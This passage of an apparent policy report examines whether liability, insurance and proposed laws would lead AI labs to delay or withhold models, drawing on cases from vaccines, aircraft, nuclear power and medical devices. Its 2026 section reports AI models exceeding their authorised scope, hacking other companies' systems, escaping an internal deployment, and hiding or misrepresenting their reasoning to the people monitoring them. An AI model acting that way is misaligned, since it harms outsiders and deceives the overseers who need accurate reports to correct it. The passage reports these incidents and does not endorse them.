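Compulsory insurance could make release much more expensive, because it could cover damage beyond what the lab itself could pay. Suppose a model has a 1.5% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster, and courts would make the lab pay in half of such cases. A lab that can pay only $500 billion has an expected liability of $3.75 billion. If release is worth $10 billion to the lab, it releases the model. An accurate premium for the whole $2 trillion would be $15 billion, so the lab would withhold the model if it had to buy that insurance. The lab has no reason to buy that much insurance voluntarily, since most of the benefit would go to the victims.

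Insurance has the opposite effect when the insurer cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one. If a lab pays the same premium whatever it releases, another risky model costs it nothing extra and the insurer pays if something goes wrong, so a fixed premium would hasten release. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the loss. An insurer can reduce it by making the lab pay the first part of any loss, or by charging less for a model that has passed certain tests. The discount would give the lab a reason to finish the tests before launch, which can delay release.

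Very little insurance of either kind exists for the largest risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI* summarises an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That would pay for about 0.2% of the damage from a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina. OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money instead, which would leave the full cost with the company. Anthropic was already using its own resources to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement.

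Anthropic similarly warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The company may also be unable to insure some smaller AI risks at a reasonable price. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic expects it could face lawsuits over harm from its models.

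Many older insurance policies do not mention AI, so they may cover it by default. National Law Review reports that insurers are now writing broad exclusions for AI and selling separate policies for it, as they did with cyberattacks years ago. If the exclusions spread faster than the new policies, labs will have to pay more of their ordinary liability themselves, which would give them more reason to delay consumer products. Labs already bear nearly all of the financial risk of a catastrophe, until their money runs out.

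Insurers can also stop an activity by refusing to cover it. Ball recalls that by the 1980s American liability law had become so unpredictable that aircraft makers, day-care providers and even towns could not always get insurance. A small AI company that could not get insurance might have to cancel a release, though a lab with $230 billion can go ahead without it.

### Making rival labs cover the shortfall

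Friedman proposes a rule he calls shared residual liability. If one lab caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of the damage, the other leading labs would have to pay the rest. He bases the rule on American guaranty funds, through which insurance companies cover the claims of a competitor that has failed. A formula would set each lab's contribution according to how risky it was, using measures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

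This would get the victims much more money. Suppose five labs can each pay $500 billion, and one causes the $2 trillion disaster. Today the victims could collect at most $500 billion. Under Friedman's rule, with equal contributions, each of the other four labs would add $375 billion, and the victims would collect the full $2 trillion.

The rule would not directly change the first lab's decision. The lab would still lose $500 billion in a disaster, so its expected liability for a 1.5% chance of one would still be $3.75 billion, and it would still want to release the model. But its four rivals would now face a combined expected liability of $11.25 billion. The lab would be only $6.25 billion better off releasing the model than withholding it, so the rivals could in principle pay it enough to withhold the model and still be better off themselves.

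Friedman expects labs to cooperate less directly, by sharing safety tools, agreeing on common practices and paying for outside audits. They might also set up a joint insurance fund, as many of the largest American law firms have done, and offer better cover to labs that met higher standards. If those standards required more testing before launch, releases would take longer. Competition law may be an obstacle, though Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably be lawful and suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. An agreement to keep a rival's product off the market would be much harder to defend than an agreement about testing.

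Rivals can also see a public launch more easily than a lab's internal use of its models. Pressure from other labs might therefore fall mainly on releases and push dangerous work inside the company, where it would be harder to monitor. Including revenue in the formula has a similar drawback, because a model that earns money from customers would increase its maker's contribution, while one used only internally would count only through its size and the computing power it uses.

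The first lab's expected liability depends heavily on when its rivals start paying. In the example, they pay only after the lab has run out of money, which is the simplest protection against moral hazard. Friedman worries that this arrangement could bankrupt a lab close to an important safety discovery, or let a less scrupulous company buy what was left of it. If the rivals instead took over after the first $100 billion, the lab's expected liability would fall from $3.75 billion to $750 million. The lab would then have less reason to delay a launch, unless it had to repay its rivals later, which Friedman suggests as one remedy.

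None of this would matter if courts rarely held labs liable. Friedman's rule covers who pays when a liable lab runs out of money, but whether the lab is liable depends on other law.

### Protecting certified labs from claims over misuse

Ball's 2025 paper proposes less liability for labs that accept outside supervision. A government commission would license private organisations to write safety standards and check each lab once a year. Joining would be voluntary. A certified lab would be protected from injury and property claims over customers' misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

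Ball compares AI with the telephone. If a criminal uses a phone to cheat people, the victims cannot sue the phone company. He thinks a lab should have similar protection because people could use general-purpose intelligence for almost anything, and no company could pay for all the harm they might do with it. He also worries that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months.

The protection would not cover harm a model caused outsiders after escaping from an internal deployment, as in the Hugging Face breach.

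Ball's proposal would speed up release in most cases. Suppose releasing a model is worth $10 billion to a lab but adds $12 billion of expected liability, $9 billion of it from customers' misuse. Today, the lab would withhold the model. If the proposal protected it from liability for customers' misuse, its expected liability would fall to $3 billion, and it would release the model.

A lab might have to wait for its first certificate, and the standards might require extra tests before each launch. Once the lab had met the standards, it would have little financial reason to keep testing for misuse. The effect could be largest for models whose weights anyone can download. Ball argues that any liability system would be close to strict liability for these models, because a developer could always have kept better control by not publishing the weights.

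He also suggests protecting labs only when the damage is below a certain amount, such as $500 million. A lab could then release a weaker model sooner because it would no longer have to pay for small cases of misuse. But it might continue to withhold its strongest model, which could still expose it to an enormous claim.

### What California adopted

California considered something like Ball's idea. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version of a bill that would have given labs civil immunity for harm from models certified by private organisations. The law firm Pillsbury called it a "certification shield" against certain civil claims.

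The version that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains no such shield. Official pages, including Sen. Jerry McNerney's, describe a voluntary system of independent assessors. Under the law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case against a lab over harm from an AI system. Ignoring a standard is not enough on its own to make a lab liable, and labs can release models without an audit.

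The law gives a lab a modest reason to complete an audit before launching a model, since a jury might treat a good result as evidence of care. The law does not reduce what the lab would pay for a disaster in the way immunity would. Its effect will take time to appear, because it comes into force on 1 January 2027 and the state has until 2028 to set the rules for choosing assessors.

### Federal proposals

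Congress has not decided who should pay for harm from the most capable models. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reported in October 2026 that competing bills were unlikely to advance soon. It also reported that some people in both government and industry opposed protecting developers from liability. They argued that the threat of liability makes developers manage risks properly.

In March 2026 the White House proposed a legislative framework that would stop states from penalising developers when other people use their models unlawfully. Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* notes that states would keep their general powers to protect consumers and prevent fraud, so the extent of the protection is unclear. If it blocked lawsuits by victims, it would speed up releases for the same reason Ball's proposal would, but it would affect the liability discussed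 here much less if it blocked only fines.

In the same week, Senator Marsha Blackburn published a draft bill that would greatly increase liability. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), developers would face both negligence and strict liability claims, including claims for financial and psychological harm. Contract terms that unreasonably limited liability would have no effect. If a developer and a business customer both contributed to the harm, the victim could collect the full amount from either, so a lab might have to pay a bankrupt customer's share.

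Blackburn's draft would give labs more reason to delay ordinary chatbots as well as their strongest models. It would let victims claim for purely financial losses, which negligence law usually excludes. That could make a large cyberattack far more expensive for the lab. If courts applied the draft like existing product liability law, it might not cover internal use, and withholding a model would then save the lab more than it does today.

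In September, Senate negotiators were considering a duty on developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that, under the bill, the government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The negotiators had published no text, so it was unclear whether victims could sue a lab for breaching the duty. The power to block releases could delay a model whether or not victims could sue.

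The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, deals mainly with transparency, audits and incident reports. Its original version would have barred states from adding their own requirements in those areas. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that in November one of the bill's authors proposed letting stronger state laws stand. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes new pressure for action, including a business group's call for AI liability rules.

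Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes provisions on testing, public reports and outside reviews, but none on who pays for harm. Under the bill, the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model that could foreseeably cause a disaster in the near future, if the disaster would cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that its developer could no longer control. Such an order could stop a lab from releasing or using a model even if the lab could never have paid for the disaster.

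## What makers of other risky products did when liability rose

American companies have stopped selling vaccines, small aircraft and materials for medical implants after waves of lawsuits, so liability can lead a firm to withdraw a product. It is harder to tell how often this happens, because recessions and weak demand often came at the same time. The most useful cases are the ones where Congress later reduced liability, because the makers could then resume sales.

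### Childhood vaccines

In the early 1980s, many more American parents began suing the makers of the DTP vaccine, which protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, claiming that it had caused brain damage and other injuries. According to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), these lawsuits rose from nine in total between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. The court said this led two of the three American makers to withdraw from the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales.

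Lederle nevertheless kept selling the vaccine, at a much higher price. Schools required children to have it, and Lederle's main rivals had left the market. When liability drives out one seller, staying becomes more profitable for the others. If an AI lab withheld its best model, a rival could likewise charge more for a comparable one.

Claims on that scale, 200 times annual revenue, would come to nearly $14 trillion at Anthropic's rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026. But Lederle's figure was the amount it might have to pay, and a company that expects to win most of its cases will expect to pay much less.

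Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Families now apply first to a federal programme, funded by a tax on each dose, that compensates them without proof of fault. They can still sue afterwards, but in *Bruesewitz* the Supreme Court ruled out claims that a vaccine's design was defective. A whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects reached the American market in 1991, three years after the programme opened. Developing a vaccine takes years, so the earlier lawsuits may have helped prompt work on the new one.

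Protection from lawsuits may also have encouraged vaccine research. In a 2004 study, the economist Amy Finkelstein found that three policies that increased the use of existing vaccines were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new ones (summarised in Galasso and Luo, 2019, *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*). The 1986 protection was one of the three, but the other two worked by raising demand, so the increase does not show how much research liability alone had prevented.

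### Small aircraft

American manufacturers shipped 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and only 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor. These aircraft range from hobbyists' propeller planes to corporate jets. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, calculate that the industry's liability expenses rose 775% between 1976 and 1986, and blame this increase for a 90% fall in sales of new aircraft.

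Cessna, one of the largest makers, stopped building small piston-engine planes in 1986, citing the cost of lawsuits, but kept selling business jets. It withdrew its simplest products and kept its most advanced ones, the opposite of the response predicted for AI labs, presumably because a jet earned enough to cover the claims it might bring. A lab could likewise drop a free chatbot that attracts many lawsuits and keep selling its best model to businesses.

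The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most product liability claims over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Previously there was no time limit. Shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000, and Cessna resumed production of piston planes. Aviation experts consulted by GAO rated the law the most important cause of the manufacturers' recovery, ahead of the strong economy and new schemes for sharing ownership of business aircraft.

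But shipments in 2000 were still only about 16% of the 1978 figure. The average price of a new piston plane rose from $162,000 in 1994 to $220,000 in 1999, so the savings on liability did not make planes cheaper. GAO's experts also attributed the earlier collapse to recessions, the cost of owning a plane and declining interest in flying. Nelson and Drews probably give liability too much of the blame. The weak recovery doesn't prove this, because makers still faced claims over each plane for its first 18 years.

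The effect of the 1994 law is also hard to use as evidence of why firms stop selling. A maker could not escape claims over old planes by closing its factory, just as a lab cannot escape claims over last year's model by withholding this year's. Only the claims that a new plane would bring should affect the decision to sell it. At a 10% annual return, a maker could cover $100 of damages due 18 years after a sale by setting aside about $18 on the day of the sale. Removing such distant claims should therefore have made new planes only slightly more profitable. If the law did cause most of the recovery, one possible reason is that claims over old planes had left makers short of money or unable to get insurance.

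The fall in sales may have made flying more dangerous. Owners kept their old planes longer, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. High prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

The same law let economists study how owners behave when they can no longer sue the maker. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) looked at what happened when planes turned 18. The makers could no longer change these planes, so any change in accidents probably came from the people who flew and maintained them. In Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok reports that the end of the maker's liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%, which suggests that owners had been less careful while they could sue the maker.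 Businesses that use AI models might also be less careful if the lab had to pay for their accidents.

### Nuclear power

In 1957, shortly before the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability for accidents. Reactor makers had told Congress that they would not go ahead without protection. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, explain that the limit is set at the most insurance the industry can get. They add that the Act should help victims get money quickly, but that capping liability does not reduce the damage from an accident.

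Since 1975, every reactor operator has been required to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers, much as rival labs would be under Friedman's proposal.

Congress limited liability before the industry had grown, so nobody knows how many reactors American companies would have built with full liability. The makers' warnings are weak evidence, since a company asking for protection has a reason to exaggerate. The protection was not enough to keep the industry growing. American utilities stopped ordering new reactors in the late 1970s and ordered none for about three decades, although the Act was still in force. Reactors had become more expensive to build, and demand for electricity had grown more slowly than the utilities expected.

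Kierans and colleagues also point out that a nuclear operator is liable for harm done by outsiders if it failed to take adequate security measures. They want AI companies to have a similar responsibility.

### Eyes-off driving

BMW and Mercedes-Benz acted much as the argument about AI labs predicts when they paused Level 3 automation in early 2026 and concentrated on Level 2. Level 3, which they had been selling in a few luxury cars, lets the driver read or watch a film in certain conditions but requires them to be ready to take over when asked. In Level 2, the car controls its steering and speed, but the driver has to watch the road.

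Kessler (2026), in *The Real AI Fear*, a Wall Street Journal column, compares the two carmakers to OpenAI and Anthropic. He expects courts to blame the driver when a Level 2 car crashes and the carmaker when a Level 3 car crashes. The carmakers cited costs as their reason for withholding Level 3, but he is "convinced the real reason is liability". If he is right, they withheld their more capable product to avoid lawsuits and kept selling the weaker one.

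Both companies gave commercial reasons. Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, said in March 2026 that there was not enough demand to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would pursue it if a viable business model emerged, according to S&P Global (2026). heise online's *Autonomous Driving* cites an earlier report in the trade paper Automobilwoche, in which BMW mentioned the limited benefit to customers. Mercedes spokesperson Tobias Mueller said that the system was expensive to develop and gave customers a narrow benefit, according to Particle.news' *Mercedes Pauses Drive Pilot Level 3, Drops ‘Eyes‑Off’ From Upcoming S‑Class Refresh*. Stellantis, which shelved its own system in 2025, cited high costs, complicated validation and limited consumer interest, S&P Global reports.

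These explanations are believable, because customers paid a lot for systems they could rarely use. Mercedes charged €6,000 to €9,000 for its version, which worked on motorways at up to 95 km/h, in good weather and with another vehicle ahead, according to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026). TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that American customers paid $2,500 a year, plus the price of the hardware, to use it at up to 40 miles per hour on certain highways in California and Nevada. BMW's system worked at up to 60 km/h, but not in rain, construction zones or temperatures below 3°C, according to BMWBlog.

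The timing also counts against Kessler's explanation. Mercedes had offered Level 3 since 2021 and BMW since 2024, and both must have known at launch that a court might blame them for a crash. If that risk had been enough to make the product unprofitable, they would have had little reason to launch it. Companies that run driverless taxis, such as Waymo, carry passengers even though they have no driver to blame.

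Liability may still have contributed to the costs. Carscoops lists extra validation among BMW's expenses, along with more complex sensors and high-performance computers. A carmaker that expects to pay for crashes has a reason to test more and to restrict the system to low speeds and good weather. Those restrictions would make the system safer but less attractive to buyers. Kessler and the companies could both be partly right if fear of lawsuits led to a limited product that too few people wanted.

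### Studies of many firms

Economists have also estimated the effect of liability on innovation by comparing large numbers of firms or products. Viscusi and Moore studied American manufacturers in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993). Galasso, of the University of Toronto, and Luo, of Harvard, later published three studies of medical devices, the first on malpractice law, the second on implants and the third on mass lawsuits. The third, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), appeared in a journal in 2026. The table lists the four studies in this order.

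| Subject | What the economists compared | What they found | Effect of liability on innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large manufacturers in the 1980s | Firms with higher and lower liability costs | At the average level, liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15% | Encouraged it, except at very high costs |
| Malpractice law | States that reduced doctors' liability and states that did not | Fewer patents for medical devices where liability fell | Encouraged it |
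| Medical implants | Patents for implants and for other devices, before and after suppliers of materials faced lawsuits in 1990 | Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others | Reduced it |
| Mass lawsuits | Device makers' new products in years with and without lawsuits | Firms were about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of the type in dispute | Delayed it and redirected it towards safety |

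Viscusi and Moore's result can be read as two opposing effects of liability. It makes risky products more expensive to sell, but it also makes safer designs more valuable. At low and moderate liability costs, the second effect was larger. At very high costs, firms did less research and introduced fewer new products. Viscusi (2012) wrote in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that a firm expecting substantial liability often does best to withdraw a product or not introduce it.

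That pattern fits the claim about AI labs, since a lab might respond to ordinary lawsuits by improving its safeguards and to a possible catastrophe by withholding the model. But Viscusi and Moore compared different firms at about the same time, so it is hard to tell whether liability affected innovation or innovation attracted lawsuits. Viscusi acknowledges this difficulty and notes that industries with rapid technological change have higher liability costs relative to their sales.

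In an experiment, he asked state judges to choose between two drugs on behalf of a pharmaceutical company. The old drug would kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new drug was one in 150,000, but the true risk could have been anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on the best estimate, 57% of the judges chose the old one. They explained that people blame a company less for a well-known danger than for a new one. For the same reason, a lab might prefer to keep selling a familiar model instead of releasing a new one that was probably safer.

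The malpractice study is about users' liability. Doctors who are less worried about being sued have less reason to pay for a device that prevents injuries, which may be why there were fewer device patents in states that protected doctors. By that logic, a hospital or bank that had to pay for an AI model's mistakes would want a more reliable model, and labs would have a reason to build one.

### Suppliers that withdrew from implants

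The implant study provides the clearest statistical evidence of liability reducing innovation. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after problems with its products. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with materials and had far more money. Other suppliers faced lawsuits over silicone breast implants around the same time. Many suppliers then stopped selling materials to makers of all kinds of implants, including those not involved in the lawsuits.

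Galasso and Luo left jaw and breast implants out of their main comparison, so the 36% fall does not just reflect the failure of those products. They also compared American implant makers with foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials outside the United States. The American firms' patenting fell relative to that of the foreign firms, which suggests that the shortage of materials caused the decline. Patenting of the materials did not fall, even at DuPont.

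In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from these lawsuits if they had not helped design or make the implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later, but never rose high enough to make up for the earlier shortfall, so much of the missing innovation was lost, not just delayed. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting any benefit from fewer defective products.

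DuPont kept making its materials, but it and other large suppliers stopped serving a group of customers who brought in little revenue and a large risk of lawsuits. An AI lab also supplies a general-purpose product, and could respond to liability by refusing to serve medical start-ups or small security firms while selling the same model to everyone else. Galasso and Luo suggest this could happen in AI, especially if many of the customers are small companies that would go bankrupt after an accident. Ball's prediction about careless start-ups rests on the same reasoning.

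### New products during lawsuits

The study of mass lawsuits comes closest to measuring whether liability slows releases. Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced about 215,000 lawsuits over 28 types of device. For each firm and type of device, the economists compared applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), their measure of new products, in years with and without active lawsuits.

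The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. During that time, other firms making the same type of device also introduced fewer new products, though the effect on them was smaller. The slowdown didn't spread to other types of device, even closely related ones, and it ended soon after the lawsuits did. Galasso and Luo found no evidence that firms patented less during the lawsuits. The firms seem to have kept inventing but delayed releasing new products.

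The makers had several possible reasons to wait. Lawsuits cost money and distract managers. A firm may also learn from a court case what the next safety standard will be, so waiting for the result can be worthwhile. Improving a design may give the other side's lawyers evidence that the old one was defective. A lab fighting a lawsuit over one model might therefore hesitate to release a safer replacement.

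Firms with dangerous products might face more lawsuits and also launch fewer new products for unrelated reasons, so Galasso and Luo checked their result in two other ways. One used types of device whose accident reports the FDA had kept in a database hidden from the public, which made lawsuits less likely. The other used a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that barred many claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Both comparisons again linked lawsuits to fewer new products. Devices introduced during or after the lawsuits were safer than those introduced before.

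This is good evidence that being sued delays new products, but the argument about AI labs mainly concerns the fear of future lawsuits. That fear could have a different effect, because a firm that hasn't been sued yet can still avoid lawsuits by improving its product. The delays were also rare, since fewer than 2% of the 2,089 types of device in the economists' data were ever the subject of a mass lawsuit.

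Other evidence is mixed. Garber (1993), in *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices*, used interviews at three large drug companies and other data to conclude that liability encouraged safer medical devices but also led companies to withdraw products that most doctors considered beneficial. Viscusi compared American states that allow punitive damages with states that do not, and found no sign that the threat of such damages reduced accidents or pollution. If companies often ignore that threat, Weil's proposal to use punitive damages against AI labs may have less effect than he hopes.

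### How AI labs differ

A vaccine maker gains little from a vaccine it doesn't sell, but a lab can use an unreleased model for its own research. Firms in the other industries may never develop a product if they expect too many lawsuits, while a lab might still train a model for internal use and decide later whether to release it. The drop in implant patents is therefore a poor guide to how many finished models a lab would withhold.

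The firms in the clearest cases could also afford to lose the product. Cessna still had its jets, DuPont had many other customers, and BMW and Mercedes sell very few cars because of Level 3 automated driving. A leading AI lab earns most of its revenue by selling access to its models, so withholding the best one puts more of its business at risk. A large technology company with other sources of income, such as Google, may be closer to DuPont's position.

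Lawsuits over medical devices can make patients and doctors more willing to pay for safety, because patients are the ones who get hurt. If an AI model helps someone attack a hospital, most of the victims will be people the lab's customers don't know, so those customers have less reason to pay extra to protect them. Liability might therefore encourage safer AI models less than it encouraged safer devices.

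Most of these industries also need government approval before they can sell a new product. The vaccines, aircraft and many of the medical devices that drew lawsuits had already passed a safety review. A lab can usually release a model without one, so liability may discourage dangerous releases that a review would have stopped in those industries.

Software makers, by contrast, have long faced little liability, partly because their licence terms limit what customers can claim. Many release products early and fix problems later. If AI labs' liability costs rise from a similarly low level, Viscusi and Moore's findings suggest that the labs would first spend more on making their products safer. A lab whose model might cause a catastrophe is more comparable to Lederle, which faced claims far larger than its sales.

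AI models also become outdated much faster than the other products. A device maker can wait out a seven-year lawsuit and then launch a successor, but a lab that waited even one year could lose most of its model's value. The lab would have a strong reason to release the model during the lawsuit or settle quickly.

A closed-source model's short life also limits future claims. When GAO wrote its report, the average general aviation aircraft was about 27 years old, and its maker could not take it back. A lab can switch off an old model to prevent further harm, but people could still be using downloaded weights decades later. If labs respond to lasting liability as aircraft makers did, they may stop releasing weights before they stop selling access to their best models.

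## What AI labs withheld and released in 2026, and the reasons they gave

Anthropic and OpenAI both held models back in 2026 and publicly gave reasons, mostly about safety and security. In June the US government also imposed limits. A lab's stated reason may not be its only one, so when labs release models and how they handle weaker ones matter as much as their explanations.

### From Claude Mythos to GPT-6.1 Astra

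Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. It announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, but until June only a small group of cyber-defence partners could use models of this class. On 21 October, Amodei told a critic at the advocacy group Encode AI that Anthropic had waited for stronger cyber safeguards, and had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

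That lead may have been short. Constantin adds that earlier in October, Anthropic said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If the lead in hacking ability lasted about eight months, Mythos was not on general sale for half of that time. Amodei listed the decision among nine that he said had cost the company commercially but made AI safer. He was defending his record five days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, so he had reason to stress both the commercial cost and the safety motive.

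The Mythos case looks more like a long delay than permanent withholding. Anthropic kept the model from the public while it built safeguards, then released models of that class. A lab might do the same because it worried about negligence claims, since better safeguards would give it a defence, or because it wanted to prevent cyberattacks, without considering lawsuits at all.

In June the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, according to the AI Futures note on public deployment. *Frontier No More*, from the venture capital firm Madrona, describes a government order that overnight switched off one of the world's most capable models, presumably Claude Fable 5. These restrictions are sometimes listed with the labs' own decisions. They count against the claim that liability would lead labs to withhold their most capable models, because the government would have had nothing to restrict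 if fear of lawsuits had already led the labs to withhold these two.

OpenAI began rolling out its best model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, but the version it sold to the public refused advanced hacking requests. Two days earlier, OpenAI had said that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities. Withholding only those abilities protected most of the model's revenue.

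On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

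OpenAI cancelled a planned public release of a finished model, which is the closest any lab came in 2026 to what the argument predicts. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and a business customer might not want it even if nobody could sue OpenAI over it.

### Anthropic's November pause

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed AI legislation and described steps that Anthropic had already taken. Three of those steps involved delay, including a six-week delay to the start of training for a future model. Press reports often conflated the three, and some described the six-week delay as a delay to a release.

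| Step | What it applies to | Reason given | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | The next model | To protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment | January 2027 at the earliest |
| Release pause | New frontier models | Misuse classifiers are not good enough | When the classifiers improve |
| Limited internal use | One frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | No date given |

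Misuse classifiers are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had found its classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He added that the pause had delayed some launches.

The pause covers "new frontier models", which excludes models already on sale and, read literally, any new model that does not advance the frontier. But the phrase leaves unclear where the frontier begins, so a mid-priced model could be either covered or exempt. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* took the pause to cover only some of the company's frontier models. If weaker models are exempt, the pause resembles a lab withholding its most capable models, but it is not evidence that liability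 would slow other releases.

Amodei wrote only that the pause was recent, so its start date is also unclear. Scripps News notes that Anthropic kept releasing models in the preceding months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, its most capable lines.

Anthropic's other two steps, restricting use by its own staff and delaying training, fit the liability argument less well. The argument assumes that a lab will keep using a model it withholds from the public, and nobody can sue over a model that does not exist. A lab might still limit internal use for legal reasons, especially after the Hugging Face breach, but those reasons would come from the danger of internal use and would not favour withholding a model over releasing it.

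Anthropic will lose less than the full six weeks to the training delay because smaller-scale research continues. Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports, citing a footnote to the essay, that this research will recover some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. Amodei called six weeks very substantial given that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

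According to Nolan, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. A lab that only wanted to avoid paying damages over a release could have withheld the model without reassigning so many people.

### The debate over keeping models inside

Six days before Amodei's essay, Axios reported that staff at both companies were discussing withholding models more permanently. Its reporter had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), both labs had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had sold, and many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Others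 thought the companies should not train new models at all.

Mills describes a fear of losing control of the models, which had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Sources said the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. A model that deceives its monitors could harm the lab's own staff and systems as well as customers, so fear of losing control is a poor reason to keep it internal. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

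Employees with direct knowledge of the models also told Axios they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. They evidently thought release was the profitable choice. They would have less reason to fear this if expected damages made release unprofitable, because executives who cared only about profit would then withhold the models anyway. The employees could be wrong about the finances, and few of them are likely to see the company's legal advice.

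OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company said it had decided to keep future models internal.

One option under discussion is to let outsiders benefit from the strongest models without using them directly. Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes limited access through products for businesses, science and mathematics. For example, a lab could sell a drug company a list of promising molecules and keep the model that produced it. That would greatly reduce the risk of misuse by customers, but the lab would find it harder to blame a customer for mistakes in the work it sold.

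### Whether other releases slowed down

Labs showed little sign in autumn 2026 of the slowdown that the second half of the claim predicts for less capable models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Sonnet 5.5 within a week. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol just after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. By then, both companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI was facing a Senate inquiry and about a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT.

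The release of Sol fits the earlier example, in which a lab that withholds its best model must quickly release a weaker one to have something new to sell. However, OpenAI may have planned to release Sol then anyway.

These models were less capable than the ones the labs had internally, but they were among the best that anyone could buy. In late September, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, placed Opus 5.5 first and Sonnet 5.5 second.

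Launches continued in October and November. DemandSphere, which tracks releases, lists what appears to be a very cheap Anthropic model from around the start of October, with prices from $0.10 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Google released the most models, with four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November by Freedom Bunker's count.

Google is a difficult case for the liability argument. If liability were the main influence on releases, Google should have been the most hesitant of the three labs. It has more money than the other two, so it has the most to lose in court, and its other businesses make it less dependent on selling AI models. KTVU reports that Google had also had an accident of its own in May, disclosed on 18 September, in which Gemini hacked into three companies during a test of its cybersecurity abilities.

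Anthropic released Opus models faster while its legal risks were growing, though the comparison is rough. It launched four versions from Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about 86 days apart on average. The next four, from 4.7 to 5.5, came about 57 days apart.

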